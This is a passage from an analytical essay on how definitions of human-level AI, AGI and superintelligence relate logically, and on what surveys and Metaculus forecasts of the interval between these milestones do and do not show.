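| Most intelligent human | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Average human | 30 | 90 | 60 |

The machine beats the most intelligent human at mathematics and faces. The most intelligent human beats the average human at mathematics and jokes. Yet the average human beats the machine at faces and jokes. So the machine would be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which makes it AI+, but less intelligent than the average human, so it wouldn't be AI.

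The order holds only if the comparison is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B is at least as intelligent as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C. Measuring intelligence with a single number guarantees this. So does requiring A to be at least as good as B at every ability, but then probably no human is the most intelligent, since even a genius is worse than average at something. The definition would have to compare the machine with the best human in each ability, as Good did.

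A single number also doesn't determine which tasks a system can do. Without an added assumption about how the number relates to tasks, a system could have a value of 295 and still be unable to do some common job. So although AI++ entails Chalmers's own definition of AI, it entails none of the five wordings in the matrix, which all refer to tasks, professions or occupations.

### Superintelligence as a kind of AGI

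Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, so the order of the two concepts is partly stipulated. They use the word "general" to rule out systems like AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which are superhuman in a single domain. But requiring generality also means that no system can be an ASI without being an AGI, however well it performs.

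The order of the definitions depends little on the stipulation. Without it, a superintelligence must still outperform large groups of experts on virtually all human tasks. If "virtually all" allows failures on 5% of tasks, and 60% of all tasks are cognitive, then by the coverage bound the system can still do at least 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 92%, of the cognitive tasks. It does these better than a large group of experts, and therefore better than the median human, so it is an AGI. The guaranteed share would drop to half only if cognitive tasks made up as little as 10% of all human tasks.

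In the main text of Aguirre's essay, superintelligence implies "full" AGI by definition, but a table in the same essay doesn't guarantee this order. The main text defines full AGI as doing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence as a capability that goes beyond this. The table defines the two terms separately. It requires full AGI to work autonomously and learn efficiently. Its definition of superintelligence requires far surpassing human capabilities across all domains and outperforming collective human expertise, but doesn't mention autonomy or learning.

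A system could answer any question better than all the world's experts together, yet do nothing until asked and learn nothing new after its training. It would fit the table's definition of superintelligence but not its definition of full AGI. The table also allows the superiority to be in speed, so a system that worked at the quality of an ordinary employee but a million times faster might qualify as a superintelligence without reaching expert level. Aguirre clearly intended the order in his main text, and someone who copies only the table loses it.

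Fox gives a more formal version of the order. He represents machines by deterministic Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs, and treats a trait such as intelligence as the set of all programs that have it. IM is the set of intelligent machines, which are on a par with humans in many, if not all, intellectual activities. SIM is the set of superintelligent machines, which far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, as in Good's definition. Fox then states that

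SIM ⊆ IM

or in words, that every superintelligent machine is an intelligent machine. He calls this "plain" from the definition instead of proving it as a theorem, and he is right that it needs little proof. A machine that far surpasses everyone in every domain is at least on a par with them in many. He adds that a superintelligent machine must also have general intelligence, meaning intelligence in every intellectual domain, so superintelligent machines are a subset of generally intelligent ones too.

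An advantage of this order is that anything true of all intelligent machines is also true of all superintelligent ones. For example, Fox conjectures that intelligence requires some speed. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each query, and suggests that people would think it less intelligent. If every intelligent machine has to finish within some time limit that depends on the length of its input, then so does every superintelligent machine.

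Even if being intelligent requires speed, Fox's definition rules out a superintelligent program that is too slow to be intelligent. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must beat them at bullet chess, in which players have very little time to think. If the definition said "virtually all" instead of "every", quick activities like bullet chess could be among the exceptions, and it would no longer be clear that every superintelligent program is intelligent.

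### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Human-level AI usually doesn't entail superintelligence. Yampolskiy describes a company that unveils a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explains that most people can't either. A machine with exactly the abilities and limits of a typical person could be human-level by several definitions without greatly exceeding human abilities.

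Yet Yampolskiy also argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He summarises his view in a formula, in which HLAI is human-level AI and SAI is superintelligence:

HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI

Yampolskiy defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can learn everything learnable, which he says humans can't do. As an example of something no human can learn, he borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about a device that scrambles the million fibres of a person's optic nerve. LeCun thinks nobody could learn to see normally through it, even if they had it from infancy. Yampolskiy then takes three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's 2014 book: one like a faster human, one like a group of humans, and one that does what humans can't. He argues that an AGI can achieve all three, so there is no difference between AGI and superintelligence.

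Even if this is correct, it doesn't show that human-level AI entails superintelligence. Yampolskiy defines AGI as far above human level and says that an AGI restricted to human domains and capacities would be human-level AI. In his formula, the "≤" represents the whole difference between human-level AI and superintelligence.

The identity is also doubtful because being able to learn something is different from being able to do it. A system that could learn all of medicine might not have studied any of it yet, and would then be worse at it than any doctor. An AGI that could learn everything might also need a thousand years to learn what a student learns in one. With enough training and faster computers, it could perhaps become a superintelligence, but it wouldn't be one yet.

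Yampolskiy draws a further conclusion about "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. He says that the debate about its speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", where a hard takeoff is a very fast one. But his identity only makes the time from AGI to superintelligence zero. With T for the date on which each milestone arrives:

T(SAI) − T(HLAI) = T(AGI) − T(HLAI)

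The right-hand side could be a week or fifty years. People who disagree about takeoff disagree about how long this period is, and renaming its end point doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Genewein and colleagues make the more modest prediction that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. This seems safe, since current models are already superhuman in many respects. But an AGI that is superhuman on many tasks need not be a superintelligence. Suppose there are 1,000 cognitive tasks, and the first AGI reaches the median human level on 600 and is superhuman on 300 of those. It is an AGI because it reaches the median on most tasks, but 300 tasks is far from "virtually all" of them. Being superhuman at a task also doesn't mean being greatly better than people, let alone than a large group of experts.

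The prediction applies more strongly to human-level definitions that say "every". A machine doesn't meet such a definition until its weakest ability matches people's, and by then most of its other abilities may be far ahead. A superintelligence by Bostrom's 2014 definition may well exist already when AI Impacts HLMI arrives. But AI Impacts HLMI doesn't entail Bostrom 2014, because machines could be only 1% better and cheaper than human workers at everything, which isn't "greatly" better. Bostrom 2014 doesn't entail AI Impacts HLMI either, so the two milestones are logically independent and either could come first.

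A human-level definition can come close to entailing a superintelligence definition if its baseline is high enough. Aguirre's full AGI matches or beats top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and he treats it as synonymous with "super-human general-purpose AI". Top experts greatly exceed typical people in most fields, so if "humans" in Bostrom 2014 meant typical people, a full AGI would probably already be a superintelligence. It would fail to qualify only if experts were hardly better than anyone else at too many tasks. Bostrom probably didn't mean typical people, but the example shows that the labels "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't determine the logical order of definitions from different authors.

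Fox discusses whether the step from AGI to superintelligence is possible. He considers the view that machines might never exceed human general intelligence, because for every activity that machines dominate, such as chess, there is another that people dominate. He finds this implausible, mainly because it treats someone like Einstein as close to the limit of how intelligent a physical system can be. That is a good reason to expect that superintelligence is possible if AGI is, but it is an argument about minds and machines, and his definition of an intelligent machine does not imply its conclusion.

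### How to write an ordered pair

To make sure that superintelligence entails human-level AI, one can write both definitions with the same domain, the same exceptions and the same side conditions, and then give superintelligence a stronger baseline and a larger margin. For example:

| Slot | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | every task on the list, apart from named exceptions | the same, with the same exceptions |
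| Domain | a published list of non-physical tasks | the same list |
| Baseline | the median professional of 2025 | the best professional of 2025 |
| Margin | at least as good | better by a stated amount, or perfect where that amount is impossible |
| Side conditions | one system, no human help, any cost | the same |

On every task on the list, superintelligence now requires at least the performance that human-level AI requires, so every superintelligence is a human-level AI. In the earlier exam example, where a 20-point lead over the best human was impossible, superintelligence now requires a perfect 100 and human-level AI requires the median professional's 75. A machine that scores 100 meets both requirements.

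Superintelligence can imply human-level AI even if the two definitions don't match exactly. The definition of superintelligence may cover more tasks, allow fewer exceptions or add conditions, because these changes only make superintelligence harder to reach. The implication can fail if an exception is added only to superintelligence or a condition is added only to human-level AI. If the definitions use a share such as 98% instead of a list of exceptions, the share for human-level AI must be no higher than the one for superintelligence.

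Superintelligence can also be defined by modifying an existing human-level definition. Replacing "the 90th percentile professional" in FRI AGI with "the best professional, by a wide margin" gives a definition that requires a commercially available system to far outperform the best employee of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks in each, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Any system that meets this definition also meets FRI AGI. A system can't outperform people on tasks they already do perfectly, but this doesn't prevent it from meeting the new definition as long as such tasks make up no more than 10% of any occupation.

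However, copying the side conditions means that a system far better than every professional would be neither a superintelligence nor an AGI if it cost six times as much as human labour or if its developer used it only in-house. For a forecast of what machines will be able to do, it is better to leave cost and availability out of both definitions.

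## Survey questions about the interval between the two milestones

An interval question is about how long superintelligence will take to arrive once human-level AI exists. In one common format, respondents give the probability of superintelligence within a fixed time, such as two years. In the other, they estimate the length of the interval, usually in months. Both formats presuppose that human-level AI comes first, and this assumption is harmless only if the definitions guarantee that order.

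### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". They asked for the probability that, "within (2 years / 30 years) thereafter", there would be machine intelligence that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The online form had "any human" where the paper has "every human", which hardly changes the meaning. Respondents picked each probability from a menu in 1% steps.

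Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. Their median probability that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years was 10%, and within thirty years it was 75%. The means were 19% and 62%, because a minority gave high probabilities for two years and another minority gave low ones for thirty. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 35 percentage points.

The four groups that Müller and Bostrom invited also differed from each other. The last column of this table is a calculation, explained below, and not a survey result:

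| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Within 30 years if the yearly chance were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 79% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 91% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 54% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 54% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 79% |

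The overall 75% depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies. The average of the four group medians, which gives each group equal weight, is 64%. Müller and Bostrom describe the AGI conference participants as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences whose participants gave 115 of the 170 replies, and they counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each.

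Some people refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, replied that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questionnaire was a waste of time. To find out whether such people would have changed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They compared these with the others only on the date of HLMI, which doesn't show whether the people who didn't answer would have expected a longer interval.

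The last column shows what the two-year answer would imply for thirty years if superintelligence were equally likely to arrive in any year after HLMI. Thirty years contain fifteen periods of two years. If q is the probability of superintelligence within two years, the probability within thirty is then

1 − (1 − q)¹⁵

For q = 10%, this is 79%. Three of the four groups gave medians within four points of the calculated value, and the philosophers' median was well below it. A typical reply therefore looks more like a forecast of an ordinary invention that might come in any year than a forecast of an intelligence explosion that starts at HLMI, which would put much of the probability into the first few years. Two numbers can't rule out an explosion that starts a decade after HLMI, though, and a group's medians need not match what any one member believed.

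Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence "in less than 30 years thereafter", but they give no probability. That is a fair summary of the AGI participants' answers, but the most-cited authors put the chance at about 50%.

They also conclude that experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades". That depends on both the interval and the date of HLMI, for which the median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Suppose one forecaster gave all the median answers and thought that the length of the interval didn't depend on when HLMI arrived. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within thirty years is 50% × 75%, or 37.5%. If one spreads the probability evenly between the known values, the chance that HLMI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows by 2070 adds about 14 points, for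 a total of just over 50%. So "likely" is defensible for 2070, which was almost sixty years away at the time, but not for a much earlier date.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents had to "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point". They then gave the chance of machine intelligence "that is vastly better than humans at all professions", which a bracket explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The two times were "Within two years of that point?" and "Within thirty years of that point?" AI Impacts used the same words in 2022, and Grace and colleagues report the medians for that survey and the one in 2023:

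| Survey | Respondents to the whole survey | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 60% |

The median answer for the two-year interval did not change in seven years, even though ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in that time. Individual answers varied widely. In 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, the middle half ranged from 1% to 25%. AI Impacts has also run a fourth survey, from 2024, which it presents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the 2023 medians are not the latest in this series.

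Respondents in all three surveys thought a dramatic acceleration of technology was more likely than superintelligence. They gave a median probability of 80% that machine intelligence would speed up technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years of HLMI. Many evidently thought that machines could transform research without becoming vastly better than people at every profession.

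The 75% in Müller and Bostrom's poll and the 50% in the 2016 survey are for intervals that start and end at different points, so the difference doesn't show that experts became more sceptical. AI Impacts HLMI is harder to reach than Müller–Bostrom HLMI, so the 2016 interval starts later, with less left to achieve, which should shorten it. But the machine must then excel at all professions instead of most, which should lengthen it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The respondents were different too. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, arguably the group most like the 2016 respondents, also gave a median of 50% for thirty years.

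The words "or vastly cheaper" should have led to much higher answers. HLMI is already cheaper than human workers when it arrives, and if its costs fell at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for computing, it would be about a thousand times cheaper after five years. That would surely count as "vastly cheaper", so HLMI would meet the question's condition well within thirty years without becoming any more capable. Respondents who gave 50% or 60% may have ignored this alternative, or they may have doubted that the costs of physical work would fall so quickly, since a roofing robot needs motors and maintenance as well as computing.

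### "All tasks" and "all professions"

In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues describe the question as about AI that performs "vastly better than humans in all tasks", but the wording in the questionnaire was "all professions". Their paper on the later surveys has "all professions" in the main text but "all tasks" in the caption of the figure with the answers. Both summaries also omit the questionnaire's alternative of being vastly cheaper.

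This may seem like a trivial difference, but the 2016 answers show how much can depend on the word. When AI Impacts asked for probabilities by given years, the median was 10% for HLMI within 20 years and 30% within 40 years. For full automation of labor it was only 3% within 50 years. One can combine the HLMI answers with the interval answers to get a minimum for superintelligence within the same 50 years:

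| HLMI arrives | Probability | Time left before year 50 | Chance of superintelligence in that time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 10% | at least 30 years | at least 50% | at least 5% |
| After 20 to 40 years | 20% | at least 10 years | at least 10% | at least 2% |

The total is at least 7%, more than twice the 3% for full automation. But machines vastly better than people at all professions would go beyond full automation, unless they were too expensive, so someone who gave all these answers would be close to contradicting themselves.

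It may be that no single respondent did this, because different random subsets answered different questions and multiplying medians is only a rough method. A plausible explanation is that the definition of HLMI, which was about tasks, appeared directly above the interval question, and respondents were still thinking about tasks when they read "professions". If so, "all tasks" misquotes the questionnaire but may be closer to what they had in mind.

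### Forecasts in months

Forecasters on Metaculus estimate the interval in months, in two questions with almost the same title. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021, question 9062) is about the first "superintelligent AI". *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020, question 4123) is about the first "superintelligent oracle", which normally means a system that only answers questions.

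The combined forecast for superintelligent AI, a question by the user casens, had a median of 42.2 months in November 2024. By 30 October 2025, Metaculus was showing 32.8 months. The oracle question, by the user Matthew_Barnett, had much shorter medians:

| Milestone after weak AGI | Date | Median (months) | Quartiles (months) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 and 141.6 | 283 |
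| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 and 120 | 320 |
| Superintelligent AI | 30 October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 and 135 | 332 |
| Superintelligent oracle | December 2024 | 19.7 | 4.5 and 119.1 | 231 |
| Superintelligent oracle | early 2025 | 19.1 | 5.0 and 97.8 | 233 |
| Superintelligent oracle | 28 October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.0 and 159 | 240 |

Small changes in these medians mean little. The oracle's median fell from 22.4 to 21.2 months in two days, according to Metaculus. On 28 October the median for superintelligent AI was 32.6 months, according to the page for casens's question. All these values are at least eleven months old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

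The question titles don't define "weak AGI", "superintelligent" or "created". The definitions have to come from the resolution criteria, the rules Metaculus uses to settle a question. If a median is quoted without those criteria, readers can't tell which definitions apply.

It also isn't obvious how the two questions relate. If any superintelligent AI could serve as an oracle, the oracle can't arrive later than superintelligent AI, so every quantile of its interval should be no longer. The medians fit this, but in late October 2025 the upper quartile was longer for the oracle (159 months) than for superintelligent AI (135 months). Either forecasters didn't think a superintelligent AI would count as an oracle, or the inconsistency arose because different people answered the two questions.

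Metaculus forecasters expected a much shorter interval than the surveyed researchers did. In July 2025, their lower quartile for superintelligent AI was about 8 months and their median about 30 months, so they gave an interval under two years a probability between 25% and 50%. The surveys' median was 10%. On the oracle question in early 2025, forecasters gave a 14.6% probability to an interval of more than 360 months, which leaves about 85% for thirty years or less, compared with 60% in the 2023 survey.

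If "weak" AGI is easier to reach than HLMI, the difference is even more surprising, because a lower starting point should make the interval longer. The Metaculus forecasts are more recent, and people choose whether to take part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The question format may matter too. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who gave probabilities for fixed years predicted later dates than people who gave years for fixed probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Both surveys used only fixed times for the interval. If the same effect applies there, some of the disagreement between researchers and Metaculus forecasters comes from the question format.

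### No place for superintelligence that came first

Suppose a forecaster uses two logically independent definitions and sees a 20% chance that superintelligence comes before human-level AI, a 40% chance that it comes within two years after, and a 40% chance that it comes later or never. What should they enter for "within two years thereafter"?

| How the forecaster treats the futures in which superintelligence came first | Calculation | Answer |
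|---|---|---|
| They count, because superintelligence exists by the deadline | 20% + 40% | 60% |
| They don't count, because superintelligence didn't arrive "thereafter" | 40% | 40% |
| They fall outside the question | 40% / 80% | 50% |

Forecasters with the same opinion can give three different answers, none of which shows that they thought superintelligence could come first. A forecaster who was certain that it would come first could reasonably enter either 0% or 100%.

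This hardly matters for Müller and Bostrom's pair, since any machine that meets their definition of superintelligence also meets their definition of HLMI. It matters more for the AI Impacts surveys, where a vastly capable machine that was too expensive to count as HLMI could arrive before HLMI does.

On Metaculus, the scale for both questions starts at 0.033 months, or about one day. In July 2025, forecasters put 1.2% of their probability for superintelligent AI below that point. This might include a machine that was both a weak AGI and a superintelligence from the start, as well as a superintelligence that appeared a year before any weak AGI. The two cases can't be told apart from this figure alone, and forecasters who thought the title ruled out superintelligence coming first may have put nothing there.

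The top of the scale has a similar problem. It ends at 600 months for superintelligent AI, and 12.1% of the probability lay beyond that in July 2025. The range beyond 600 months covers both an interval of 51 years and a future in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence, which are very different forecasts.

Consistency checks don't reveal beliefs about the order either. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers about the dates of milestones because the probabilities fell over time, which they call "logically impossible". They report no invalid answers to the questions about what would follow HLMI. An answer to an interval question passes this kind of check if it gives thirty years at least as high a probability as two years, whichever milestone the respondent thinks comes first.

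A simple remedy would be to ask first for the probability that superintelligence arrives before human-level AI, and then to ask about the interval assuming it doesn't. On Metaculus, a scale that included negative numbers would also solve the problem.

### Median intervals and median dates

People often estimate the interval by subtracting the median date of human-level AI from the median date of superintelligence. This can be badly wrong even if everyone puts the milestones in the usual order. Here are three invented forecasters:

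| Forecaster | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2060 | 30 years |
| B | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| C | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2052 | 2 years |

The median interval is 2 years, but the median dates are 12 years apart. The median date for human-level AI comes from B and the median date for superintelligence comes from C, so the 12-year difference isn't any respondent's forecast of the interval.

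The gap between the median dates can also be shorter than the median interval. If A answers 2030 and 2041, B answers 2040 and 2070, and C answers 2041 for both, the median dates are 2040 and 2041, one year apart. The three intervals are 11, 30 and 0 years, so the median interval is 11 years.

Means don't have this problem. In the table, the mean dates are 2040 and 2051, and the mean interval is the difference between them, 11 years. But this works only if every forecaster gives a date for both milestones, and a single answer of "never" leaves the mean undefined. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of the averages for their poll, in which 28 respondents ticked "never" for a 90% probability of HLMI.

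Adding a median interval to a median date is just as unreliable. In late October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first weakly general AI system was 27 September 2027. Adding the 32.6 months from casens's question gives June 2030 for the first superintelligent AI. That same week, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was June 2033. The sum therefore puts superintelligence three years before general AI.

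Forecasters may not have believed this. Hundreds of people answered the interval question and well over a thousand answered each of the questions about dates, so the forecasts don't come from a single group. The forecasts for the interval and for the date of weak AGI also both have long tails towards high values, with a quarter of the probability for the interval beyond 135 months. The median of the sum of two such quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians, so June 2030 is probably too early.

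Questions that ask for the probability within a fixed time don't even provide a median interval to add. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, so the 50% mark falls somewhere between those times. It comes after about 13 years if the yearly chance stays constant at the rate implied by the two-year answer, or after about 19 if the probability rises in a straight line between the two answers.

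## When respondents date superintelligence first

At least two surveys, one of AI experts and one of the American public, have asked the same people when they expect human-level AI and when they expect superintelligence. Comparing each person's two dates shows whether anyone expects superintelligence first.

### Experts in 2009 and the public in 2023

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people, 17 of them active in AI research, at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. Respondents gave dates for four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing a Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and reaching superhuman intelligence. Nobody put superhuman intelligence before any of the other three, though some gave it the same date. Respondents disagreed widely about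 the order of the other three, and the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also stresses this disagreement.

Some of the experts thought doing Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test. One argued that a machine can pass the test only if it hides its mental superiority. Another thought that to pass the test, a machine would need the intelligence of a Nobel-level scientist and would also have to fake human irrationality and emotions.

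By the same reasoning, a superhuman machine could exist before any machine passes a Turing test, because a machine could be far better than people without being able to imitate them. Yet none of the experts gave an earlier date for the superhuman machine. They may have thought that such a machine would quickly learn to imitate people, or they may have assumed that "superhuman" comes last.

Twenty-one people are also too few to show that hardly anyone puts superhuman intelligence first. If 10% of researchers in the field did, a random sample of 21 would still include none of them about 11% of the time. The sample wasn't random either. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

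The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has asked the general public. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 as part of the institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Three questions began "If you had to guess" and asked how many years from now "the first artificial general intelligence will be created", then the same for "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left all three terms undefined, because they wanted people to answer according to their own understanding of the words. Respondents could also say that the AI already existed or never would:

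| | Median | "Already exists" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | 2 years | 34% | 2% |
| Human-level AI | 5 years | 23% | 4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 5 years | 24% | 3% |

Researchers often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms, but these respondents evidently thought AGI was easier to achieve than human-level AI. Someone who answered 2 years for AGI, 5 for human-level AI and 4 for superintelligence would have put superintelligence after AGI but before human-level AI.

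Nobody seems to have published a count of the respondents who dated superintelligence before human-level AI. The 2023 report doesn't include one, and neither does the results section of Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), a paper on the AIMS data from 2021 and 2023 (3,500 people). The count can't be worked out from the medians, which are both 5 years.

The other two columns do show at least one inverted answer, provided that everyone answered both questions. If there had been none, everybody who thought superintelligence already existed would also have thought that human-level AI did, so the share for human-level AI would have been at least as large. It was smaller, at 23% compared with 24%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because 24% means at least 23.5% and 23% means less than that. Similarly, more people answered "never" for human-level AI than for superintelligence, so someone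 must have expected superintelligence but not human-level AI. But the same few people may account for both differences, so the columns don't show how common such answers were.

The exact number of respondents who date superintelligence first should be easy to find, because Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have published the individual answers to their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Anyone could compare the two dates each person gave.

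Later AIMS surveys don't seem to have produced newer dates for these milestones. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports forecasts from the November and December 2024 wave only for when AI will be sentient and when its welfare will be an important social issue. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no dates for AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence.

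### What medians reveal about individual answers

If the same people date both milestones and the median for superintelligence is earlier, at least one person must have given an inverted answer. Equal medians don't show that nobody did. Here are five invented respondents, with answers in years from now:

| Respondent | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Superintelligence first? |
|---|---|---|---|
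| 1 | 2 | 6 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | no |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | no |
| Median | 5 | 5 | |

Both medians are 5 years, but two of the five people put superintelligence first.

Most respondents may have dated superintelligence before human-level AI even if the two milestones have the same distribution of answers. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years for human-level AI and, in the same order, 7, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years for superintelligence. The mean and median are the same for both milestones, but four of the five people expect superintelligence a year before human-level AI.

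The median forecast for superintelligence can be earlier than the median for human-level AI even when only one respondent puts superintelligence first. If five respondents expect human-level AI in 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 years, and the same five, in the same order, expect superintelligence in 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 years, the medians are 6 years for human-level AI and 5 for superintelligence. Only the third respondent put superintelligence first.

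The rule can also fail if the medians leave out people who answered "never", as the AIMS medians do. Suppose three people expect human-level AI in 2, 10 and 20 years. The first expects superintelligence in 5 years, and the other two think it will never exist. Nobody has put superintelligence first, but its median without the "never" answers is 5 years, compared with 10 for human-level AI. Counting "never" as later than any date avoids this problem. Few AIMS respondents chose "never", so leaving them out probably made little difference.

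### Comparing different respondents

Medians reveal even less about the order when different people answered the two questions. Etzioni's 2016 poll, for example, asked only about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, 80 of the 193 fellows replied:

| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | none |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
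| Never | 25% |

The median answer in Etzioni's survey was therefore "more than 25 years", or later than early 2041. The median date for HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's poll was 2040, so comparing the two gives the usual order. But the AI Impacts survey from the same year as Etzioni's dated its more demanding HLMI to 2061. Comparing Etzioni's result with that date doesn't settle the order, because "more than 25 years" could mean 2045 or 2145. Neither comparison shows how any one person would have ordered the two milestones.

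Combining surveys can also make it look as if people expect superintelligence first when nobody does. In 2023, the American public's median estimate was that superintelligence was 5 years away, or about 2028, while AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Together, these results seem to show that people expected superintelligence 19 years before human-level AI. More likely, the public expected everything sooner and had less capable machines in mind.

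Even two samples of the general public can differ a lot. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS survey to 1,099 US adults from the panels they normally use and to 1,510 recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, an online platform. After weighting both samples to match the census, they found statistically significant differences on 82% of the items.

AI Impacts avoids this problem by assigning questions at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the respondents, so the people who answer one question should be similar to those who answer another. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues found a large gap between the two in all three surveys:

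| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, wrote that full automation is "logically required to be before HLMI", though strictly the two could also arrive together. Her medians from the 2016 survey, for people who gave years for fixed probabilities, show how much the question matters:

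| Probability | HLMI, asked directly | All occupations, asked after specific ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 40 years | 90 years |
| 90% | 100 years | 200 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. First, only respondents who were asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little, since it could account for the gap only if respondents expected decades of disruption. Second, people who were asked about full automation had already estimated when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and had named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. That seems a better explanation, because it made them think about the hardest cases just before they answered.

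The gap is too large and too consistent to be chance, so researchers must judge the two milestones by different standards. But the gap doesn't show that any of them would put full automation after HLMI if asked to date both. Someone who saw the two definitions together might notice the connection and change one of the dates.

A survey could also make superintelligence appear to come before human-level AI. If one group dated superintelligence with no preparation and another dated human-level AI after reading a list of difficult jobs, the median date for superintelligence might well be earlier, even if every respondent would have put human-level AI first when asked about both.

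### Why someone might put superintelligence first

A survey respondent who expects superintelligence in 4 years and human-level AI in 8, like the fourth in the table, may be using definitions that don't guarantee the usual order. Most published pairs of definitions don't. For example, the respondent may expect a brilliant program in 4 years but think robots will need 8 to master physical work. The grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving thinks a machine will probably be vastly superhuman at many occupations by the time it is human-level overall, so some people may call it a superintelligence before then.

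The respondent may also take "human-level" to mean at human level but no higher. If you describe a runner as "club-level", people will assume the runner isn't an Olympic champion. On that reading, AI could skip human level, and a machine with human limits might come later or never, since there would be little reason to build one. Müller and Bostrom's phrase "at least as well as" rules out this reading, but nothing in the AIMS questions does. This reading might explain why a few more people answered "never" for human-level AI than for superintelligence.

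The respondent may also have misunderstood a term. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence is any program that beats people at something, such as chess, will say that it already exists. The AIMS survey may have encouraged other misunderstandings. Before the forecasts, respondents saw a statement about banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which makes AGI sound like superintelligence. Other items were about AI emotions and suffering, so some people may have taken "human-level" to mean a machine with feelings. When a survey deliberately leaves a term undefined, these readings aren't strictly mistakes, but an answer can still be about something quite different from what readers of the results will assume.

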